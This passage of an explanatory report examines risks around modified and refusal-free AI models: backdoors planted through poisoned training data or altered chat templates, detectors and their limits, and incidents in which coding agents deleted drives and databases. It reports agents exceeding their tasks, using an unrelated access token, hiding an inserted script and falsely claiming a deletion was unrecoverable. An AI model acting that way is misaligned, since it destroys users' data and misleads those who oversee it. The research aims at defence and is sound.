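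Scanners can disagree about the same file. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's scanner does not, and vice versa. Clean results from two scanners are better than a clean result from one, but neither scanner examines what the model will say, so scanning does not protect against hidden behaviour in the weights.

### Are users of refusal-free models more exposed?

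Suppose the woman with the private letters decides to use a modified model. She now depends on four parties: the original developer, the producer who removed the refusals, the redistributor who compressed the result, and the maintainers of the program that runs it. Assume that each has a 1% chance of being compromised, and that the four chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is:

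1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

If she used the developer's official copy in the same program, she would depend on only two parties, and the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 2.0%. The 1% figure is invented, and the real one may be far lower. At 0.1% each, the total for four parties would be about 0.4%. The parties are also unlikely to be equally reliable. If the redistributor's chance of being compromised were 5% and the others' stayed at 1%, the total would rise to 7.8%, so choosing a careful redistributor can matter more than shortening the chain. A compromised party would not always lead to an infected laptop, since a GGUF file gives an attacker far fewer opportunities than a script does.

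Nobody appears to have measured whether refusal-free models carry malware more often than other models. Siddiq, Qin and Nguyen and their colleagues did not report separate results for refusal-free models. The known cases show that attackers use the "uncensored" label as bait. One of the six linked repositories in the May case advertised an uncensored model, as did some of the five malicious models that 黃 described. But the other five repositories promised ordinary models, and the most successful fake copied a privacy tool, so attackers seem to imitate whatever people are looking for.

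Refusal-free models may carry a somewhat higher risk of malware than ordinary models. People can usually get an ordinary model from its developer, whereas refusal-free models come mostly from strangers. Hugging Face also deletes some of these models, which may send users to less familiar accounts and hubs for copies. However, most repositories of modified models hold compressed copies, often in GGUF, a data-only format that should lower the risk. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the rate of confirmed malware in refusal-free models with the rate in ordinary community models of similar age, format and popularity.

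## Can a modified model hide behaviour from its user?

A modified model can work normally for months and then give a false answer, insert a link or take a harmful action when a particular phrase or situation appears in its input. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and whatever sets it off a trigger. Malware scanners can miss a backdoor, and a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on ordinary tests. However, researchers made all the backdoored models in the studies below, and a large survey of published files found no malicious examples of the easiest kind of backdoor to make.

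### Weights and templates

A backdoor can be in a model's weights. Someone trains the model on normal examples mixed with examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns both. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction, unlike malware in a model file, which runs when somebody loads the model. Like a trained refusal, the instruction isn't written as a separate line in the file, so nobody can find it by reading the file.

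A backdoor can also be in the chat template, with no change to the model's weights. The template is a program that runs every time the user sends a message, so it can contain conditions. Ordinary templates use them to handle conversations in which the model can call tools, for example. A malicious template can check the user's message for a trigger and, if it finds one, add an instruction that the user never sees.

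A producer who removes refusals is already changing the weights and could add a backdoor at the same time. Putting a backdoor in the chat template requires no training. GGUF files contain the template as well as the weights, so a redistributor could alter the template while repackaging an honest producer's model.

### What an altered template can do

Researchers at Fujitsu and the security company Pillar Security tested template backdoors on 18 open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion weights (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*). They asked each model 500 factual questions with the original template and with an altered one, both with and without a trigger phrase, which was ordinary wording that a user might add to a question.

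The models answered an average of 89.6% of the questions correctly with the original template and no trigger phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger phrase. Using only the phrase or only the altered template changed accuracy by just 1.7 percentage points on average.

The wrong answers were plausible enough that someone who didn't already know the right ones would have no reason to doubt them. For example, a model normally said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a priest, but when triggered, it said his father had wanted him to become a doctor.

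| Model | Weights | Correct answers normally | Correct answers when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 90.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 92.8% | 29.6% |

In each pair of related models in the table, the larger one gave fewer correct answers when triggered. The attack depends on the model following instructions, and a more capable model follows the hidden instruction more reliably. Fogel and colleagues saw the same link between following instructions and successful attacks but say they have not shown that one causes the other.

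In a second test, the hidden instruction told the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They never did so without the trigger, but when it was present they included the address in 90% of answers if it was to be visible, 81% if it was to go in a part of the reply that readers don't normally see, and 67% if it was to be in coded form. The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models using four programs for running models, including llama.cpp. The results differed little between programs, so switching programs would not protect a user.

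Agents are more worrying because they can act on the hidden instruction. Fogel and colleagues tested agents built on three models on two public sets of tasks. Their 3,868 runs included some without the trigger or with the original template. On the first set, the triggered agents did what the attacker wanted in 69% of runs with OpenAI's 20-billion-weight model, 61% with a Mistral model and 19% with Qwen 3. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%.

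On the second set, the Mistral agent chose the attacker's tool in 83% of triggered runs. OpenAI's model chose it in 34%, but it had also done so in 17% of runs without the backdoor, so the backdoor accounts for only about half of the 34%.

In most failed attacks on Qwen, the model either focused on the user's task or reached its text limit before it finished reasoning, so its lower rate doesn't mean that it resisted. Whenever an attack succeeded, Qwen mentioned the hidden instruction in its written reasoning, so a user who read the reasoning might have noticed.

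The task sets included defences against malicious instructions in web pages and emails. Most made no real difference, because the hidden instruction came from the template, as part of the model's standing instructions. One defence cut the Mistral agent's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on two widely used agent programs. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. The shop and the card were fake. A coding agent added the attacker's script to a web application and didn't mention it when it explained its changes. These trials show that the attack can work in real software, but there were too few to show how often it would work.

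The researchers uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face and then removed them. The site's automatic scans, which look for malware and unsafe code, raised no warning because the templates contained neither. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

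### Published templates

In *Trust at Inference Time*, research for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson investigated whether anyone was using the attack, beyond showing that it works, by collecting the templates in GGUF files on Hugging Face. The site listed 156,838 GGUF models in January 2026. Removing duplicates and irrelevant entries left about 1,200 distinct records, which Hodgkinson compared to find roughly 50 templates worth inspecting.

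None of the templates was malicious. Some templates inside the files differed from the ones shown on the models' pages, but most of the differences were stylistic or adapted the template to a particular program. Hodgkinson concluded that malicious templates were a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

The survey is good evidence that malicious templates were not common in January 2026, but weaker evidence that there were none. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the same site in April, many more than Hodgkinson inspected, though the definition of a distinct template may differ between the two counts. They also warn that an attacker who expects an inspection can disguise the condition. And the survey doesn't cover files uploaded since.

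### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each, and planted a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after the trigger.

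Planting the backdoor took 250 poisoned documents at every model size, and 100 were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Those models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this didn't protect them.

Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the way people make modified models. They fine-tuned a finished Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger appeared. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference. The backdoor had no substantial effect on the model's ordinary test scores.

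These small numbers matter most when the producer is honest. A dishonest producer chooses all the training examples and can use as many poisoned ones as necessary, but an honest one who fine-tunes on data compiled by strangers could unknowingly include a few hundred poisoned examples and publish a backdoored model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to teach models a harder behaviour than producing gibberish. They trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. When triggered, the agent was supposed to download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was any folder path containing a particular company's name, so a victim's own request could set it off.

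The largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the malicious command for 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path. The smallest, with 600 million weights, did so for 13.1%. The models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they scored about as well on ordinary tests as models trained without poisoned data.

Hu and colleagues tried each request 32 times and counted it towards the 92.7% if the command appeared at least once. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate for a single attempt could have been as low as 8%. That would still be dangerous in an agent that encounters the trigger every day.

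The attack also needed about 500,000 poisoned documents. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate averaged only 10.5%. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests in a single run. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many a complicated backdoor needs.

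### Whether more training removes a backdoor

Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that several kinds of safety training left their backdoors in place and that one kind made them harder to detect. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the folder-path trigger worked on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

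Other backdoors fade, such as one Souly and colleagues planted that made a model switch from English to German. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened it, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Methods designed to remove backdoors work better than ordinary training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one that made removal more successful in the tested models, even though the researchers did not use the trigger. But nobody can yet prove that a model is clean afterwards. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concluded this in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme that an American intelligence agency began in 2020.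 They found that removal could reduce the threat, but that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model was still an unsolved problem.

A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few hundred of their own letters should therefore not expect this to remove a backdoor. The experiments above tested further training, not abliteration or compression. However, abliteration targets the refusal signal, so there is no obvious reason it would remove an unrelated backdoor.

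### Why trying the model out proves little

Many people judge a download by using it for a while. Suppose that a trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 prompts of the kind a user writes, and that the user tries 1,000 such prompts at random. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

The user would miss the backdoor about 90% of the time. They would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

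Even a prompt that contains the trigger may not activate the backdoor. If the backdoor worked on only 8% of prompts containing the trigger, 1,000 prompts would fail to reveal it about 99% of the time. A user who did get a false answer would also have to recognise it as false, which would be difficult with answers like the one about Tesla's father.

Users are more likely to find a backdoor by accident if part of its trigger can set it off, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often worked. In one very small model, a single fragment set the backdoor off about half the time. Having more users also makes discovery more likely. If 1,000 people each tried 1,000 prompts, they would meet the trigger about 100 times between them, but each person would probably see at most one odd answer and might never report it.

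The example also assumes that the user's prompts resemble the ones the attacker had in mind. A trigger that depends on a company's folder names might never appear in a home user's prompts. That user would come to no harm, but their long and satisfactory experience would not be evidence that the model is safe for the company.

### How well detectors work

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft have built a scanner that searches for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on, so the scanner has the model produce hundreds of pieces of text and looks for fragments that keep recurring. It then checks whether any of these fragments changes the model's internal activity in the way that triggers do. The scanner needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a hosted model.

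*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a low rate would cause problems on a large hub. Suppose 10 of 10,000 modified models have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would find about 9 backdoored models and flag about 200 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 20 of its warnings would be correct.

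A clean result would be more useful. With the same invented figures, passing the test would lower the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000.

That calculation applies only to the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers, and that its developers acknowledge context-dependent triggers may be harder to reconstruct. The scanner should also miss a template backdoor, because that kind leaves no memorised poisoned examples in the weights.

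Other detectors have similar gaps. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of one detector on six models with a type of backdoor it wasn't designed for. It failed because its assumptions didn't match how those backdoors worked. Reese and colleagues found that statistical checks on the weights were fast but lost much of their power on large models. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but needed far more computing. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem and consider the traditional methods obsolete for them.

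Some researchers try to detect when a backdoor activates instead of looking for its trigger. In laboratory models, simple classifiers that read the model's activations have done this with scores above 99%, on a scale where 50% is guessing. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that building such classifiers requires prompts that set off the backdoor, which a user wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports, however, that the classifiers also worked when built from general examples without the trigger. Researchers haven't settled whether this would work on a backdoor made by a real attacker.

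A detector may also give a useful hint without finding the trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produces prompts close to a suspected trigger. In one test model, the trigger was a label containing the word "deployment". The method ranked prompts about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An expert could investigate from there, but most home users could not.

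### What a user can check

The template is the easiest part to check because it is readable text. A user can extract it from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one in the developer's repository. An added condition would show up as extra lines. Fogel and colleagues have published a tool for this comparison. It should use the template inside the file because the one on the model's page may be different.

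A template that differs from the developer's is not proof of an attack, because redistributors also change templates to fix faults or suit a particular program, and some copies are outdated, like the one that spoiled Fafuła's stock-market experiment. Fogel and colleagues think these harmless differences would cause too many false alarms for a company that checks files automatically. A person with one file can instead load the model with the developer's official template, which bypasses the redistributor's version. But the official template may not suit a model that its producer has trained to use a different format.

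A user can check a weights file by its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash, so if it matches the one the publisher calculated and listed, the download is complete and nobody has altered the file since then. But the hash will also match if the publisher put a backdoor in the file before calculating it. Someone who takes over the publisher's page can replace both the file and the listed hash.

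Comparing a modified model's hash with the developer's official one can't show whether the producer also added a backdoor, because removing the refusals changes the hash anyway.

A digital signature solves the problem of an attacker replacing the published hash. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file came from the holder of that secret key and hasn't changed since. An attacker who stole only the publisher's account could not produce a valid signature. Signatures also work for pseudonymous publishers, since they can show that a new file comes from the same key holder as earlier ones.

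However, Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or verifiable records of how the files were made. OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, has announced a November talk in which Fogel and Hofman will argue that each template needs a signature and a hash distributed with it. They have proposed adding templates to CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components, so that publishers could sign them. They are also releasing a scanner that checks templates for suspicious patterns.

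A change record can describe how a producer modified a model, which a signature can't. A good record identifies the exact original model, the method, the training examples, and who compressed the result and with which program. Someone with enough skill and computing power could then repeat the work and compare the two models. Many producers publish much less, and some don't name their method. Until someone checks it, a record is only the producer's own account, and a dishonest producer would leave out any poisoned examples.

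Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations use such provenance checks as one defence among several, alside filters and continuous monitoring of the model's behaviour. Provenance checks don't show how the model will behave when a trigger appears. If the woman with the private letters downloaded a signed model, she could use the signature to confirm who published it and that nobody had changed it since, but not whether the publisher had added a backdoor or unknowingly passed on somebody else's.

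## Can an unlocked system damage files or devices?

An AI system can damage files if it can act on them, and switching off its permission checks takes away the user's chance to stop a mistaken command. Agents have erased a developer's drive and deleted company databases while working on much smaller tasks. Third-party add-ons for agents can also infect a computer with malware. A chatbot that only writes text cannot damage files or devices unless someone follows its bad advice.

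### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, the agent program runs it on the computer, and the model uses the output to write the next command. A permission check pauses the loop before the command runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) when Anthropic introduced an automatic alternative in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

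Suppose the woman with the private letters asks an agent to delete duplicates, and the model mistakes two drafts of one letter for copies. If the check is on, she sees a command that names the file and can refuse it, but if it is off, the agent acts on the same mistake and deletes the draft before she has read anything. A modified model would add to the risk, since removing refusals can change a model's decisions and an altered chat template can direct its actions.

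People switch the checks off because they can't start a long task and walk away if the program keeps stopping to ask. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off, and that 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, so some users who think their checks are on have mostly disabled them.

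### Three losses

Google's coding tool Antigravity, released in November 2025, has a Turbo mode in which the agent can write code, create files and clean up folders autonomously, according to Notebookcheck. A developer named Tassos M. asked the agent in this mode to clear a project's cache, a store of temporary files. The agent instead ran a command on his whole D: drive and permanently deleted its contents, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. He couldn't recover the files, but according to a report in the AI Incident Database, he had already backed up most of them on another drive. It is unclear what Google changed afterwards.

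In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building apps, deleted a live database of executive contacts during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been working with the agent for nine days. It told him that he couldn't undo the deletion, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr, Lemkin's company, blamed the false answer partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation about backups. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them.

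PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was working in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in login details. It found an access token (a string of characters that a program uses like a password) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live data, which was stored on that volume.

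The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

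Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete anything. He claims that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but a program that contacted Railway directly could delete a volume at once. Railway now delays both kinds of deletion, as well as the deletion of backups.

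Of the three users, only Tassos had clearly switched the checks off. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor had to ask before running commands. He and Lemkin had relied on written instructions, which a model processes as text and may fail to follow. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and the Replit case supports that conclusion.

Crane also published a statement in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The statement is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain itself will write something plausible, and the Replit agent had been wrong about a feature of its own platform. The cases also aren't a measure of how often agents destroy data, since the cases became known only because the owners complained in public.

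### How much the approval prompt protects

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users seem to read some requests, because they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work.

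Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

This is the best argument for switching the checks off. If a person stops only one dangerous command in seven, removing the prompts gives up little protection and saves dozens or hundreds of interruptions a day. But the testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing the prompts with its own product. Someone reviewing commands on a company's live database would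 probably catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous ones, but might still tire as the prompts accumulate.

The study better supports replacing the human reviewer with an AI model than having no reviewer. Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands to its auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews each risky action before it runs. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), and the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but users who had chosen another setting could keep it.

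Auto mode does less well on the mistakes that agents make in real work. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly flagged the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

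Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap may partly reflect differences in the work people choose each mode for, and an AI model did the grading. Anthropic gives no figure for sessions with every check off, so the comparison doesn't measure how much protection people lose by turning the checks off.

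How much a missing check matters also depends on the model. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did what the attacker wanted in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Anthropic's latest models did so in an average of 0.09% of attempts with the checks off and never in auto mode. The test left out the protections that both companies build into their own browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

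### Add-ons from strangers

Many agents accept add-ons called skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, for tasks such as preparing a certain kind of report. The user has to trust the author of each skill as well as the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, explain that a skill's scripts run with the user's full access to the computer, usually after very little scrutiny. One skill they found was labeled a calculator but gave an outsider control of the machine.

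Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, then ran the 4,287 skills that matched in an isolated environment containing fake passwords. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 1 in 630 of those collected. A single attacker who imitated well-known brands had made 54.1% of the malicious skills. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The true number was probably higher, because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

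Other registries have had much higher rates. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones, or 12% (The Hacker News, 2026). One campaign accounted for 335 of them. Those skills told users to install a supposedly necessary program that was actually an infostealer for Macs. Without that campaign, the rate would have been about 0.2%, close to what Liu and colleagues found elsewhere. The risk to a user therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker has recently flooded the registry.

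*SkillSieve* (2026) compares Koi's figures with surveys that found problems in 13.4% or 26.1% of skills, but those surveys counted security weaknesses, which can be honest mistakes. The number of malicious skills has kept growing, and Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes a later count for the same assistant.

Removing a malicious skill doesn't necessarily remove its copies. In July 2026, an attacker published "improved" versions of popular Claude Code add-ons that worked like the originals but also installed a password stealer on Windows. By 26 November the attacker's account was gone, but 413 copies were still online, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026). Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that one fake was still in a public directory, which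 listed it as having passed three security scans.

A permission check offers limited help against such add-ons. In one of the fakes, the malware started during installation, before the agent had any work to do. In other cases the agent might ask before running the add-on's script, but a user who has just chosen the add-on will probably say yes.

Scanners help only a little more. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested a scanner from the network company Cisco on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. In its default configuration, it caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 55% of the harmless ones. The team's own system, which also runs each skill in a restricted environment, caught 85% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. If malicious skills were as rare as Liu and colleagues found, even this system would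 give about 60 false warnings for every correct one.

Attackers can also get past a scan. The security firm AIR made a harmless fake skill that passed the scanners it faced, including Cisco's, and AIR claims it reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). Attackers have also copied existing skills and added malicious code later. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

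### What limits the damage

Limiting what a wrong command can reach protects a user more than approval prompts do, because the prompts fail so often. Each way of limiting this has a drawback.

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves open | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | The agent can't reach files outside it | Damage to anything the user puts inside, and leaks if it has internet access | Each new tool needs setting up, and the user has to copy results out |
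| Backup that the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of files | Stolen data, and work done since the last backup | Storage, plus time to restore files and check them |
| Narrow credentials | Access to systems that the task doesn't involve | Mistakes within the task | A separate token for each job, and tasks that fail when a token allows too little |
| Delayed deletion | Immediate loss of hosted data | Data that the agent overwrites or sends elsewhere | Very little, where the provider offers it |
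| Automatic reviewer | Most clearly dangerous commands | Actions that the reviewer wrongly thinks the user approved | Some extra computing, and an occasional harmless command blocked |

A backup is the easiest of these safeguards to justify, since it works whatever the cause of the loss and doesn't interrupt the agent. Tassos kept most of his files because he had a second drive. The PocketOS backups failed because the same command could reach both the backups and the original data. But a backup can't help someone whose agent has installed a password stealer. People who try unfamiliar add-ons get more protection from an isolated environment that contains no real passwords.

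According to Anthropic, isolation is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the internet or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation. An environment can also look isolated when it isn't. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code in 2026 to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led back to the originals. During cleanup, the agent followed them and deleted about 48,000 live files in less than two minutes. It also destroyed the stored history that could have restored them, and there was no remote copy. The account comes from a single Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is less reliable than the other cases.

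A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the PocketOS loss, whatever the agent tried to do, because the deletion would have failed. Narrow tokens are less convenient, since the user has to find out what each one allows and create another whenever the task changes. Railway's customers could choose among several levels of access, but Crane ended up with the widest without realising it.

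The woman with the letters needs much less than a company does. She can copy the letters into an isolated environment without internet access, let an agent running on her own laptop sort the copies, and keep the originals outside. She could then switch off the prompts, because the worst likely result would be a spoiled set of copies. She would still have to set up the environment and check the sorted letters before replacing any originals. If she gave the agent her whole home folder and email password to save that effort, one wrong command could delete the originals or send them to someone else.

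## What do users of hosted services risk?

Someone who tries to jailbreak a hosted model can lose the account and, in serious cases, be reported to the authorities. Unofficial sellers of access can read every message their customers send, supply a weaker model than advertised, and alter the answers. Some people who used access that ran on stolen accounts have been sued.

### What the provider sees and does

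A provider receives every message in full, including jailbreaks that fail. OpenAI analyses what people write and how they behave, using AI models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. One strange request may look innocent, but rewording the same refused question ten times creates a visible pattern. Staff may then read the flagged conversation, along with anything the user pasted into it. If the woman with the private letters tried to jailbreak a hosted chatbot while it was summarising them, a stranger would be more likely to read them.

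Providers' published rules describe penalties that are possible but not certain. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* state that "breaking or circumventing our rules and safeguards may mean you lose access". According to its help page *Why did I receive a warning about my account?*, a warning does not suspend the account, but further violations may lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) also lists warnings, suspension and termination. Users may notice weaker service before any of these, since Anthropic can add instructions to a suspicious conversation or stop the reply.

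OpenAI also forbids customers to share login details and holds them responsible for everything that happens under the account. A parent could therefore lose an account because a teenager experimented with jailbreaks on it. According to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people whose individual accounts Anthropic has banned for violating its usage policy can still log in to export their data. That doesn't help someone whose software depends on the account, and other providers may not offer the same option.

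OpenAI may notify the police of imminent threats, and Anthropic reports child abuse material to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash matching, which finds copies of known abuse images, so most concerned material users uploaded rather than anything a jailbroken model wrote.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million for the second half of 2024. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 for every 100 appeals. In late 2024, it overturned 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals, about 4 for every 100.

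These totals cover every kind of violation, including signing up from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, and one person can open many accounts, so they don't show how many people lost an account over a jailbreak. Still, tens of thousands of users lost access by mistake, at least temporarily. There were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans, so there may have been more mistakes than overturned bans, although spammers with throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal.

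### Who the sellers are

Some companies that resell access to hosted models, such as OpenRouter, disclose where they send requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines resellers that don't, which it calls shadow APIs. (An API is the connection through which other software uses a model.) These services sell access through their own accounts and serve countries where the developer doesn't offer its models. Customers use them because they are cheaper or because OpenAI's API isn't directly available in places such as China, Russia and Iran.

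The team found 17 of these services, and 187 academic papers had used them. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the services. Four had closed by the time the team wrote up its results, and customers who had paid in advance would have had little chance of a refund.

### How often the model is the wrong one

Three 2026 audits compared sellers with the official services. Zhang's team tested three shadow APIs chosen partly for their popularity. Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial services in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 in *What the Middleman Delivers*.

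| Audit | Sellers | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 3 | Each model's typical answers with those of known models | 11 of 24 combinations of seller and model didn't match the advertised model |
| Lin, Wan and colleagues | 10 | Features of the answers, such as the length and structure of the reasoning | 13% to 97% of "GPT-5" answers looked like GPT-5's, depending on the seller |
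| Wu and colleagues | 20 | Accuracy on the same questions as the official model | 9 sellers gave clearly different results for at least one model |

Some of the 11 mismatches in the first audit may not be fraud. In four, the model appeared to be newer or larger than the one the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and in one it appeared to be another version of the same DeepSeek model. These five could be harmless updates or errors in the test, which was wrong about 4% of the time when the researchers knew the true model. In the other six, the model appeared to be weaker than the one ordered. For example, two of the three sellers answered requests for GPT-5 with output that resembled that of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.
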